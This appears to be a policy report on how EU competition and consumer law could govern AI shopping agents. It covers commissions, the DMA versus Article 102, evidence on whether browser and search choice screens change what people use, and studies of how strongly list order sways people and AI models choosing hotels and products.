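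The strength of that reason depends on the product. Muse and Dots already ask users to approve each purchase, so for now the rule would only require their makers to add one sentence to a screen users already see. It would burden them more once agents routinely bought without asking. A provider with a conflict of interest would also want the confirmation to be as quick and forgettable as possible. Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. That should stop the worst designs, but users can also forget a plain, honest screen.

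EU law is stricter about financial advice. Since 2018, advisers who present themselves as independent have not been allowed to keep commissions from the firms whose products they recommend, although they may pass the money on to the client. If the same rule applied to shopping agents, users would not have to judge whether a commission had influenced the choice. The rule would also remove income that can pay for free agents, so more people would have to buy a subscription or go without.

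That loss would hurt small companies most. Google and Meta can run a free agent at a loss for years, while a startup may have no revenue except commissions. Even the Commission's milder rule favors large companies, since it lets a rich company's subsidized agent buy without asking the user but requires a startup's commission-funded agent to stop and ask. A duty that applies to companies of every size is fair to users, but it could strengthen the companies that the DMA was written to restrain.

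## The case for using existing competition law first

The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law, and the Digital Markets Act doesn't cover most shopping agents. Under Article 102 of the EU treaty, competition law already applies to any dominant company, whatever service it sells, so an authority could open a case without first deciding whether an agent is a search engine or a virtual assistant.

ICLE, a US research center, and France's Autorité de la concurrence would both rely on existing law for now, but for different reasons. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that lawmakers built the DMA for an earlier kind of platform and should rethink its whole design. The Autorité sees real risks in agents and wants authorities to use all existing laws, including the DMA, before anyone writes a new one.

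### ICLE's objections to extending the DMA

The DMA's recitals include strong network effects among the features that lawmakers thought could turn a platform into a gatekeeper. Network effects make a service more useful to each person as others join. People use WhatsApp because their friends do, but nobody gains much from a neighbor's use of ChatGPT. ICLE therefore argues that AI markets needn't end up dominated by one company the way earlier digital markets did. It adds that data is becoming more abundant and that startups keep attracting investment.

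ICLE also objects to the content of the rules. Nearly every duty in the DMA is based on conduct by a particular large company that a competition authority had investigated. Many of these duties target companies that run a platform and also sell on it, though an agent maker such as OpenAI could control access to customers without selling goods or hotel rooms of its own. This is a good point, but it supports writing a different rule as much as it supports waiting.

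The case for waiting is that lawmakers would have to predict how the technology and business models will develop, and a wrong guess could discourage companies from trying other designs. A rule written around OpenAI's original Instant Checkout, for example, would have been out of date within six months.

ICLE accepts that the DMA can handle AI features inside services the Commission has already designated. It wants a new framework for standalone agents, but doesn't say what that framework would contain or how to tell when to adopt it. It also concedes that waiting too long could let new gatekeepers become entrenched. Until a framework exists, competition law would have to cover standalone agents, and in its submission to the French inquiry ICLE calls that law flexible enough to deal with companies that shut out competitors.

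ICLE gets its money from individuals, foundations and businesses and does not disclose its donors, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. Readers therefore can't check whether the donors include any company that makes agents or would have to follow the rules ICLE opposes.

### What the market figures support

The Autorité took its figure for the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, more than 84% in May 2026, from a June 17 French news report on Sensor Tower's data. 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) gives shares of 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. No other assistant reached 5%.

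These shares appear to come from adding up the monthly users of every assistant, including more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Someone who uses all three would be counted three times. The figures also cover every use of an assistant, including homework and programming, so they are weak evidence of who controls shopping.

The market-share figures lend ICLE some support. ChatGPT had more than half the market until January, and *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) describes Gemini as the challenger. A leader that loses ground this quickly isn't secure. But Gemini belongs to Google, which says its monthly users rose from 400 million to more than 900 million in the year to May 2026, a higher count than Sensor Tower's. Assistants do compete, but one of the companies gaining from that competition is among those the DMA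 was written to restrain.

The Autorité agrees with ICLE that agents seem to lack direct network effects, and adds that this may help newcomers, but it does find indirect ones. An agent with more users collects more information about which answers work. It also attracts more software developers, payment companies and advertisers, which make it more useful. Advertising income can add to the effect by paying for a free service that brings in more users. ICLE's claim that network effects are weak therefore seems more convincing for a chatbot that answers questions than for an agent with a merchant catalog, apps and ads.

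### What the French authority recommends

The Autorité published its opinion in July 2026, after receiving about 40 contributions to a public consultation. Its six recommendations create no binding rules. The opinion also makes no finding against any company and excludes the relationship between agents and search engines.

The Autorité's first recommendation is that authorities apply current law in full. If an innovation needs specific measures, they should start with soft instruments such as guidelines, which explain how an authority interprets the law without adding new duties. Any new legislation should come from the EU rather than France alone. The Autorité reasons that lawmaking is too slow for this technology, and most contributors also wanted a stable framework.

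It suggests another route, modeled on the DMA's specification procedure, in which the Commission spells out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. That procedure can be quick, as with Android, where the Commission opened it in January 2026 and issued its order in July. But the Android order elaborates a duty that Google already had, and an informal version for OpenAI would have no existing duty to elaborate.

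The second recommendation calls for vigilance under competition law, and two of its three points concern the subjects of choice screens and ranking rules:

- On defaults, authorities should watch whether people can in practice choose and use agents that compete with those built into the products of large technology companies.
- On ranking, they should watch how agent makers define and apply the main criteria by which agents select, rank or recommend services.

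Neither point requires an agent maker to publish its criteria. Yet the opinion describes retailers who can't work out why agents show some offers and leave out others. One retailer wanted agent makers to explain their rankings and perhaps offer a way to contest them. The recommendations don't include such a procedure.

Agent makers told the Autorité that advertising can't influence their agents' answers because a separate system displays the ads. They gave the inquiry no similar assurance about other partnerships. That gap matters more than the ads in a hotel search, because a chain with a partnership could get a better place in the answer itself, where nothing marks it as paid.

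The opinion also describes a default that neither a choice screen nor a ban on self-preferencing addresses. An agent that reorders coffee every month may keep buying the same brand without checking whether its price has risen or a better brand has appeared. If the agent's maker steered the user toward that brand at the start, every automatic order repeats the steering. New brands would find it hard to win such customers because nobody is comparing brands, and the user could overpay for years.

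Two further recommendations could help indirectly. The fourth asks France's consumer protection authority to enforce existing law on agents, or adapt it where necessary, and asks the state's digital experts to run technical tests. The Autorité has begun such testing with a small experiment on the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The fifth asks companies to let people move to another agent without losing much information. Anthropic and Google already offer tools for importing what another assistant knows about a user. These tools suit people who switch completely, but not those who use two agents side by side, and the company losing the customer could block the export.

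The remaining recommendations concern cloud marketplaces for AI models and open technical standards. Together, the six recommendations rely heavily on authorities noticing problems, and a skewed ranking is hard to notice.

### How a case over an agent's ranking would run

Suppose a user in Lyon asks an agent for a hotel in Chicago, and the agent keeps placing its maker's own lodging service above equally good offers on Booking.com. The European Commission or the Autorité could open a case under Article 102. It would have to define a market, show that the company dominates it, identify abusive conduct and show that it could harm competition.

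The market consists of the products that customers treat as substitutes. The agent's maker would argue that people also find hotels through search engines and booking sites, and its share of a market that wide would be small. The authority would prefer a market for AI assistants alone. Italy's competition authority set some precedent for this when it treated AI chatbot services as a market in its case against Meta.

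A company is dominant if it has enough power to act largely independently of competitors and customers. EU courts treat a market share of 50% or more as strong evidence of dominance, and the Commission's guidance is that dominance is unlikely below 40%. Even in the narrow market, ChatGPT's 46.4% falls between the two thresholds and Gemini's 27.7% is well below both. The combined 84% doesn't establish dominance, because the law adds companies' shares together only if they act as one in the market. The company could also point out that people use several agents at once. ICLE cites scholars who think market shares understate competition in innovative industries, and that investment and the arrival of new companies are better measures there.

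OpenAI, the company closest to dominance among assistants, doesn't run a hotel service. Google does, but its assistant, Gemini, isn't close to dominant. An authority that wanted to act against Google would probably start from Google's power in search or phone software and argue that Google uses that power to promote Gemini.

That would be a tying case. According to ICLE, an authority has to prove that the two products are distinct, that the company dominates the market for the first, that users have no real option to get the first without the second, and that the practice can exclude competitors. The Commission has won such cases against Microsoft and Google. A win here would help other assistants reach phone users, but it wouldn't change the order in which Gemini lists hotels.

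For conduct, the authority must show that the company departed from normal competition. The Court of Justice held in its 2024 Google Shopping judgment that a dominant company doesn't automatically commit an abuse by favoring its own products. Article 102 is broader than the DMA's ban in one respect, because it also covers a dominant company that applies unequal conditions to comparable business partners and so puts some at a disadvantage. If ChatGPT were dominant and ranked hotels by the commissions they paid, an authority could at least try this argument.

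The evidence would be harder to gather than it was for a search engine. In Google Shopping, the Commission examined results from about 1.7 billion searches. An agent's answer depends on the wording of the request and on what the agent has stored about the user. To separate favoritism from personalization, the authority would need the company's logs and probably a way to rerun requests while changing only the ownership of an offer or the payment for it.

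Proving the effect on competition is probably the hardest step today. The authority doesn't have to wait until Booking.com goes out of business, but it must show that the ranking can weaken competition, not just that one company lost some sales. Agents still bring such a small share of visits to shopping sites that Booking.com could make up most of its losses with customers from elsewhere. Proof will get easier as agents grow, so the law works best once much of the harm is under way. Unlike a gatekeeper under the DMA, the agent's company may also defend itself by showing that its ranking benefits consumers enough to outweigh the damage.

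### Would the case come too late?

The Google Shopping case, which took 14 years including appeals, is the standard example of how slow competition law is. The seven years before the Commission's 2017 order matter most here, because Google had to comply while it appealed. At that pace, a case opened today would produce an order in 2033, a longer wait than the four years ChatGPT has existed.

But Google Shopping was slow for reasons that may not recur. The Commission tried for years to settle with Google and failed, and it was developing a largely new legal theory. Its case over Facebook Marketplace, which also concerned a company promoting its own service, ran from June 2021 to November 2024. Amazon's commitments on its main purchase button came about two years after the Commission opened its investigation. The DMA decision on Google Search took 28 months from the start of proceedings. On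 these figures, the DMA is not much faster once a company resists.

The DMA's advantage is that its duties apply before any case begins. Some gatekeepers change their products without a decision against them, as Apple did with its browser choice screen. A decision under Article 102 binds only the company it names, so the authority has to prove dominance and harm again for the next company.

Supporters of existing law reply that an authority can act before it finishes a case. The Commission may order interim measures if it finds a probable infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The Autorité cites the orders that made Meta reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants. The Commission issued its order six months after it opened proceedings.

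Six months is fast enough to matter in this market. However, Meta had excluded its rivals through published terms, which the authorities could order it to suspend. In a ranking case, the authority would first need evidence that the agent favors certain offers, and would then have to say how the agent should rank them instead. So interim measures look more promising for disputes over defaults and access than for disputes over ranking. For ranking, the authority might do better to order something simpler, such as showing a competing offer beside the company's own until the investigation ends.

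## Whether choice screens change what people use

Regulators who order choice screens assume that some people would use a different product if asked to choose. Europe has used choice screens since 2010, first for browsers and later also for search engines. The measured effects range from almost nothing to a doubling of one small browser's use on iPhones. The effect depends heavily on how many people saw the screen and how well they knew the alternatives.

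### Browsers and search engines before 2024

Microsoft's browser ballot is the oldest case and probably the least informative. Internet Explorer lost share in Europe while the ballot ran, from 2010 to 2014, but it also lost share elsewhere because Google's Chrome was growing quickly around the world. Changes in its European share are therefore weak evidence of the ballot's effect.

Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, measured how Google's share of mobile search changed after authorities in the European Economic Area (EEA), Russia and Turkey weakened its position as the preset search engine. They compared this with the change in countries where no authority had acted. Google lost less than 1 percentage point in the EEA and more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey.

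The three remedies differed. In the EEA, the screen Google introduced in 2020 appeared only when someone set up a new Android device. In Russia, all Android users, including those who already had a phone, got a screen listing Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. In Turkey, the competition authority made Google change its contracts so that phone makers could negotiate a different default, but there was no screen.

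Yandex, a Russian search engine, was a strong competitor in Russia and was willing to invest in Turkey, but Google had no comparable rival in the EEA. In a 2023 draft, Decarolis and colleagues conclude that a choice screen can hardly affect competition without such a rival. They also simulated showing the European screen on every Android device and, separately, always listing the strongest local competitor. Each change would have reduced Google's share by about 3 points. That figure may be too high, because the draft's estimate of the European screen's actual effect is somewhat higher than the published paper's.

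The European screen also launched at a bad time. Search Engine Land's *Google's search choice screen had virtually no effect on search market share* notes that the pandemic disrupted phone production and sales just after the March 2020 launch, so fewer people set up new phones.

Google had tried a weaker version in April 2019. When people opened its app store after an update, they saw a list of five search apps and a list of five browsers, and could install as many as they liked, according to an appendix by Decarolis and colleagues. The browser list had a negligible effect, probably because installing another app isn't the same as changing the default.

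DuckDuckGo, a search engine that hoped to gain from such screens, had expected far more. It tested a menu of search engines on 12,000 people in the United States, the UK and Australia. Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020) reports that DuckDuckGo concluded the menu could cut Google's mobile share by 20%, 22% and 16% in those countries. Everyone in the test saw the menu, whereas in Europe only people with new phones did. Even so, the gap between that forecast and a loss of under 1 point is a reason to be careful with tests that companies run on their own behalf.

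### Firefox after March 2024

The best evidence on the DMA's own screens concerns Firefox, Mozilla's browser. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. From the 15th month after the DMA's duties took effect, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones, and 12% higher on Android, than it would have been without the screens.

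Those percentages apply to a small base. Over the four years, Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily users on iPhones and 3.9 million on Android in the EU, which has about 450 million people. By rough arithmetic, the screens added somewhat less than a million daily users on iPhones and nearly half a million on Android. That is a large gain for Mozilla but a very small change in the browser market.

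The difference between the two systems seems to come mostly from who saw a screen. Apple showed one to every iPhone user in the EU who opened Safari after updating to iOS 17.4, whether the phone was new or old. Google showed its screen mainly on new or reset devices, and only where Chrome was the default. Akesson and colleagues estimate that Firefox use rose by 33–68% among the Android users who saw it. The estimate is rough because it relies on a survey of how many people planned to buy a phone and on assumptions about Samsung devices.

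The iPhone figures also rose in two steps. The increase was 55% to 60% from the fourth month to the tenth, then reached 98% by the thirteenth. Between the tenth and thirteenth months, with iOS 18.2 in December 2024, Apple showed a new version of the screen to people who still had Safari as their default. The old version had a "Not Now" button. The new one made people scroll through the whole list and choose, and it put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. The timing suggests that the second screen worked, but it is unclear which of the changes was responsible, or whether simply asking again was enough.

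Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the study's authors. The comparison with other countries makes the result more credible than a company's press release, but the data cover only Firefox, so they can't show whether its new users switched from Safari, Chrome or another small browser.

Figures that come only from companies are harder to interpret. DuckDuckGo told the British competition authority that, in countries where its name is about as well known as in the UK, people chose it about 40% more often on Google's updated Android choice screen than on the old one. Without the starting share, readers can't tell whether that was a rise from, say, 1% to 1.4% or from 10% to 14%.

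### Asking people to choose and paying them to try

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on why people stay with Google. They recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States, nearly all of whom used Google for most searches, and recorded their searches through a browser extension for about two months after the experiment began.

Researchers asked one group of people to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group picked Microsoft's Bing. Among the few people who had started with Bing, 14% switched to Google.

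Another group could earn $10 by using Bing for two weeks, and 58% of its Google users did. When the researchers then asked them to choose a search engine with no more money on offer, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. That is about 19% of all the Google users in the group, compared with 1.2% of those who only had to choose. Most of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected.

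A third group was offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to switch back afterwards. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted still used Bing. Some had come to like it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to change back or hadn't bothered.

People prefer Google partly because they have never used anything else, and a choice screen doesn't change that. Using a model based on these results, Allcott and colleagues predict that choice screens on Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year each, because many would be stuck with a search engine they liked less. A delayed choice screen looks best in the model. If browsers started with Bing and asked people to choose some time later,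 Google would lose 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

The experiment covered only desktop computers, two search engines and people who take paid surveys. Microsoft shared Bing's data with the researchers, and several of them have worked for Microsoft or consulted for Google. But the experiment's main result matches what happened in the EEA, where the search screen also had very little effect.

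### Which details of a screen matter

*Can browser choice screens be effective?* (Akesson, Luca and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment for Mozilla that tested different choice screen designs. About 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated Android phone or Windows computer. Some got a preset browser, and the rest saw one of four choice screens with the browsers in random order. Of the people who chose their browser, 98% expected to keep it for the next six months, compared with 49% of those who got the preset one.

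Most participants in the experiment still chose Chrome, at 54% to 62% depending on the design. About 20% picked Firefox, a far larger share than use it on phones. People in an experiment pay more attention than people trying to get a new phone working, and they don't have to use the browser they choose.

The order of browsers on the screen clearly affected what people chose. On the simulated phones, which listed the browsers vertically, 15% of people chose Samsung Internet when it came first and 7.5% when it came fourth. Across both devices, Chrome's share fell from 63% in first place to about 56% in fourth. The effect was weaker on Windows, where the browsers appeared side by side. A random order doesn't remove this effect, but it stops any one browser from always benefiting. Google used to list the five most popular browsers first on its DMA screen, and has shuffled all 12 since August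 2024.

When the choice screen appeared only after people clicked the preset browser's icon, 19% chose that browser, compared with 11% when the screen appeared during device set-up. Yet Apple's real screen, which appears when someone opens Safari, helped Firefox far more than Google's, which appears during set-up. Reaching all existing users seems to matter more than timing.

Descriptions and ratings probably matter less. Mozilla emphasizes that extra information cut the combined share of Google's, Samsung's and Microsoft's browsers from 73% to 70%, but the overall pattern of choices didn't change by more than chance could explain. Fletcher and Vasas (2024), in *Implications of behavioural economics for the pro-competitive regulation of digital platforms*, read the same experiment as showing no significant effect of information. They also reviewed tests by DuckDuckGo and the consumer group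 BEUC, and concluded that only ranking has a clear and robust effect, though a fairly small one. Moving Google off the first screen lowered its share by 5 percentage points in DuckDuckGo's test and 2.1 in BEUC's. About 80% of people chose Google when it was on the first screen.

Regulators could go further, for example by always listing the phone maker's own product last. Fletcher (2023), in *Choice Architecture for end users in the DMA*, warns that this would inconvenience people who want that product. She thinks people are more likely to pay attention to a choice if it is prominent, well timed and impossible to skip.

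A choice screen also has to change the places where people start. On most Android phones, Chrome stays in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen even after someone chooses another browser. People can reach a search engine through a browser, a search bar on the home screen or a voice assistant, and changing one does not change the others.

### How far this carries over to agents

A choice screen for agents would probably get more people to switch than the European search screen did, because this time Google has a strong rival. ChatGPT has a larger share of the market for AI assistants than Gemini, even though Google's phones come with Gemini. Android users would recognize both names, much as Russians recognized Yandex.

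For the same reason, the screen might do little for small companies. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, asking people to choose moved users mainly toward the brand they already knew. On Android phones, a screen could well shift people from Google's agent to OpenAI's and leave a startup's agent with about as many users as before. That would weaken Google's position without making the market for agents much less concentrated.

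People can also use several agents at once. ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without a phone or operating system of its own, which suggests that presets have mattered less for assistants than for search. If that continues, a choice screen would solve a smaller problem, and people's selections on it would be a weaker guide to which agents they buy through. Someone could pick Claude on the screen and still ask ChatGPT to find a hotel in Chicago.

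Switching may become harder as agents do more. In Allcott and colleagues' model, the cost of switching between search engines is negligible. An agent that holds a user's card details, remembers which hotels they disliked and reorders their coffee every month is much harder to leave. A choice screen shown at setup would then matter more than it does for a browser, and one shown a year later might change very little. Tools for importing another assistant's memory are little help to someone who only wants to try a rival for one trip.

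An agent's memory of its user also weakens the case for a delayed choice screen. People who stay with a search engine after two weeks have mostly learned that it is better than they thought, but people might stay with an agent because it already has their data. A policy that assigned everyone a rival agent for a month could lock them into a different company's product.

An agent is also harder to judge than a search engine. People search many times a day and can see when the results are bad, but they may book a hotel only twice a year, and an agent doesn't tell them when it misses a cheaper room. So a trial period that teaches people a lot about Bing might teach them little about how well an agent shops.

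### When access is the obstacle

Two European decisions from the summer of 2026 dealt with the more basic problem that some agents couldn't reach users on workable terms.

Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said when announcing the order against Meta (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). Meta then shut out rival assistants, leaving only its own, Meta AI. When the European Commission objected, Meta offered them access for a fee. In April the Commission found that the fees had, at first sight, the same practical effect as the ban, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

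On June 9 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until its investigation ends (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026)). The order can last until June 2029. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This objection has some force for OpenAI, but much less for a company like Luzia, which could hardly afford whatever Meta charged. Meta had also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, but the Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

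A choice screen in WhatsApp would have been useless during the ban, because Meta AI would have been the only assistant on it. Now that rivals are allowed back, a screen could make a difference, since Meta AI is built into the app, while users have to know about a rival and look for it.

The Commission's July order on Android makes Google share phone features with rival assistants, which affects what an assistant can do once someone has chosen it. A choice screen introduced before rivals have that access could backfire if people picked ChatGPT, found that it couldn't do what Gemini does on the same phone, and went back to Gemini convinced that Google's agent was better. Allcott and colleagues found that people learn from trying a product, and this hurts a rival whose product can't use all the phone's features. It therefore makes sense to settle access first, although a store could still refuse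 the agent a user picked, as Amazon refused Muse.

### What a trial would have to measure

Existing studies offer a good model for a trial but no results on agents. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment on search engines with 15 groups, some on desktop computers and some on iPhones. Some iPhone users run a small script that shows them a list of search engines and sets the one they pick. In one version Google comes last, and in another it is missing. The researchers use Safari history to see what people actually do, and check again after a delay.

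A trial for agents could randomly assign Android users, on both new and existing phones, to see no choice screen, a screen in random order, or a screen that appears after a month with an agent they didn't choose. It would need to run for a long time because the effect of the DMA screens on Firefox was still growing after a year, and an agent's memory builds up over months.

The researchers should mainly measure the share of people's purchases and bookings that go through each agent, because counting selections on the screen would miss people who choose one agent and shop with another. They need to include agents that people open in a browser or inside WhatsApp, as well as the one the phone's button opens. They should also record how long people had used their old agent and whether they moved its memory to the new one. If people with a long history rarely switch while new users often do, the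 obstacle is memory, and rules on moving data would help more than a better choice screen.

An experiment should give some participants rival agents with the same access to the phone that Gemini has, and give others those agents as they are now. Otherwise, if a choice screen had little effect, it could be because people like Gemini or because the alternatives don't work properly.

None of this would show whether users end up better off, because a choice screen could increase competition between agents and still leave people paying more for hotels. The trial should therefore also give agents some identical tasks, such as booking the two nights in Chicago for at most $400, and compare the total price of each booking with the best offer available at that moment.

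A trial needs large groups to detect small effects. Distinguishing a rival with 10% of purchases from one with 12%, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 3,800 people in each group, which is more than Allcott and colleagues' entire sample. Google and Apple could easily run such a test, since they constantly test designs on their users. But Fletcher and Vasas point out that outsiders would have trouble checking it, and they want the Commission to oversee such tests where it doubts that a company is complying.

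Independent researchers would have to recruit volunteers who let them record what they buy. Those volunteers would probably read a choice screen more carefully than most people do, so a trial could overstate the screen's effect, as earlier tests seem to have done.

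## How far the order of options moves people and AI agents

In the tests of choice screens, a better place on the list raised a product's share by 2 to 8 percentage points. A hotel search returns a much longer list, so its order could matter more. When a user delegates the booking, an AI model reads the list instead, and the effect of position depends on the model. Researchers have studied this effect in both people and models, mostly by shuffling a list and checking which choices change.

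### What random order reveals about people

Clicks alone are poor evidence of a position effect. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who search for a Chicago hotel click the first result and 10 click the fifth. The booking site put that first hotel at the top because it expected people to want it, so the hotel might have drawn 25 clicks even in fifth place. In that case, position would account for only 5 of the 20 extra clicks, and the hotel's appeal for the other 15. The old claims about airline reservation screens also failed to separate the two effects.

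Randomizing the order of hotels separates the effect of position from the effect of quality. If every hotel is equally likely to appear in each position, the hotels in first place are on average no better than those in fifth, so any difference in how often they are chosen comes from their position.

Booking sites rarely shuffle their results, because doing so loses them sales. Expedia showed hotels in random order for about a third of the searches in one data set, to train its ranking software without the influence of the existing ranking. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used that data and found that people clicked on and booked higher-placed hotels more often even when the order was random. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its place on the list no longer affected whether they booked it.

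Ursu explains this with a model in which a shopper examines hotels one at a time and stops when another look isn't worth the effort. The average position effect was $1.92, lower than earlier estimates from data without random ordering. If each step down the list is equivalent to a price increase of about that much, moving a hotel from first place to tenth is like raising its price by roughly $17. That can decide between two similar hotels, but it wouldn't outweigh a much better deal.

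A low rank also hurts some sellers more than others. Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li (2014), in *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, combined data from about a million sessions on the travel site Travelocity with randomized experiments on a hotel search engine, and found that a low rank hurt higher-class hotels more.

These experiments used pages of search results, whereas an AI assistant might show three hotels that take seconds to read. Order would probably still matter in such a short answer, even though it takes little effort to read, because order also mattered on choice screens, which are much shorter than a page of hotels. None of these studies shuffled the recommendations inside an AI assistant's answer and recorded what people bought. OpenAI or Google could easily run that experiment.

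*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares how people and AI models chose songs from a list of titles in random order. Most of the models showed little position bias and people showed more, but the results for shopping are less reassuring.

### A mock shop for AI agents

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and had the AI models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, with all the information on the page itself. The researchers instructed each model to choose a good product for someone who had stated no particular requirements.

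For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, changed the prices, ratings and review counts at random, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to random products. This let them estimate the effect of each feature separately. Their statistical model gives every product a score, U, which adds up the contributions of its place, labels, price, rating, reviews and the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product j is

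P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)]

where exp is the exponential function. A higher score wins a larger share of the picks, but a lower-scoring product still wins sometimes.

If order had no effect, eight identical products would get 12.5% of the picks each, and each row would get half. Putting the study's estimates into the formula gives very different shares:

| Model | Top row's share of picks | Best place | Worst place |
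|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | Top row, second column (27%) | Bottom row, first column (3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | Top row, first column (37%) | Bottom row, third column (4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | Top row, third column (20%) | Bottom row, second column (6%) |

All three models picked more often from the top row, but the best position within that row varied by model. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product in the bottom right corner got 4.5% of the picks. Moving it to the second column of the top row raised its share about sixfold, while moving it to the top left corner raised its share only to about 11%.

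The same estimates show how much more a seller could charge in the top row than in the bottom row without losing picks. For Claude Sonnet 4, dividing the weight of the top row by the weight of price gives 1.224 / 1.623, or 0.754, and exp(0.754) is about 2.13. A product could therefore cost 113% more in the top row and sell as well as it did in the bottom row. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures are probably less reliable, because most of the random price changes were within about a third of the original price.

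Order still mattered when the researchers gave the models the products as a plain text list, the kind of data that sellers send through commerce protocols, so page layout doesn't explain the effect. First place did best with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and third place did best with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The position effect can also change without warning. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which slightly favored the bottom row, with the official release, which clearly favored the top row. The official version's preference for the top row then grew between August and September 2025, although the model's name stayed the same.

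The "Sponsored" label affected choices much less than position did. It lowered a product's chance of being picked, but with Claude Sonnet 4 an 8% price cut would offset that. A seller who paid for a place in the top row would still gain far more from the position than they lost from the label.

### What first place is worth

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the value of a cue more directly. They showed AI models two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a sentence to one, such as "Recommended by audio experts." They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, to find the price at which the model chose it only half the time. The price increase needed to reach that level is the sentence's "price-equivalent".

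The measure separates cues that look equally strong when prices are equal. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with an added cue, whether that was a best-seller claim or a dull sentence about a printed serial number. Once prices differed, the best-seller claim was worth a 13% premium and the serial-number sentence 2%.

The researchers put the product with the added sentence first in exactly half the trials, which kept order from distorting the results and let them measure the effect of position. GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The share rose to about 65% when the added sentence had little influence on the choice. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers also tested Jev, a 2026 model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev chose the first option in 60.1% of trials.

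When the two products were equally priced and neither had an added sentence, the models nearly always chose the first. With the models that respond strongly to price, though, first place was worth a premium of at most 3.2%, or about $12 on a $360 hotel stay, so a small discount on the other product could outweigh it. First place was worth 14%, or about $50, with GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% with Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which largely ignored price.

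A product's position in the list also changes how well a seller's claims work. With GPT-4o, the sentence "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth a 7.1% premium for the product listed first and nothing for the product listed second.

Averages can completely hide the effect of order. An agent that always takes the first option will choose each product half the time if the researcher swaps the order evenly, and will appear indifferent between them. Llama 3.1 8B took the first option in about 97% of trials, so Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparisons between models. Their study is limited because every trial offered only two options and each category had only six pairs of products.

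### Hotels and the models of 2026

Hotel tests on newer models show weaker order effects overall. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 booking tasks based on 179 real New York hotels and presented each task in two orders. Five small open models chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels' features, though some still favored one position. Alibaba's Qwen3 models mostly chose the hotel listed later, and the larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 chose the earlier one 56% to 66% of the time.

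The preferences of these 23 models differed widely. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393, a gap that a perfectly neutral order of options would not remove.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on lists of five invented hotels. On average across the models, the first hotel got about 22% of the recommendations and the last about 19%, while an even split would give each hotel 20%. First place was worth $11.70 a night compared with the average of the other four places. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended the first hotel about 26 percentage points more often.

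For comparison, Ursu's figure implies that first place on Expedia was worth about $5 more than the average of the next four. The comparison is loose, because Ursu measured the effort of looking and Baig and colleagues measured the final choice. The results from Baig and colleagues also need confirmation from another group, because every Claude and Gemini model gave the same answer each time the team repeated a question five times, which is surprising at a setting that adds randomness.

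*Advertising to Agents* (2026) helps explain why the results vary so much, though it tested AI models choosing between software tools rather than shopping. When the two listings were identical, two small OpenAI models chose the first 72 percentage points more often than the second. For the smaller model, the gap fell to zero when only one tool could do the job. Claude favored the second place, choosing the first in only 21% of trials with neutral listings.

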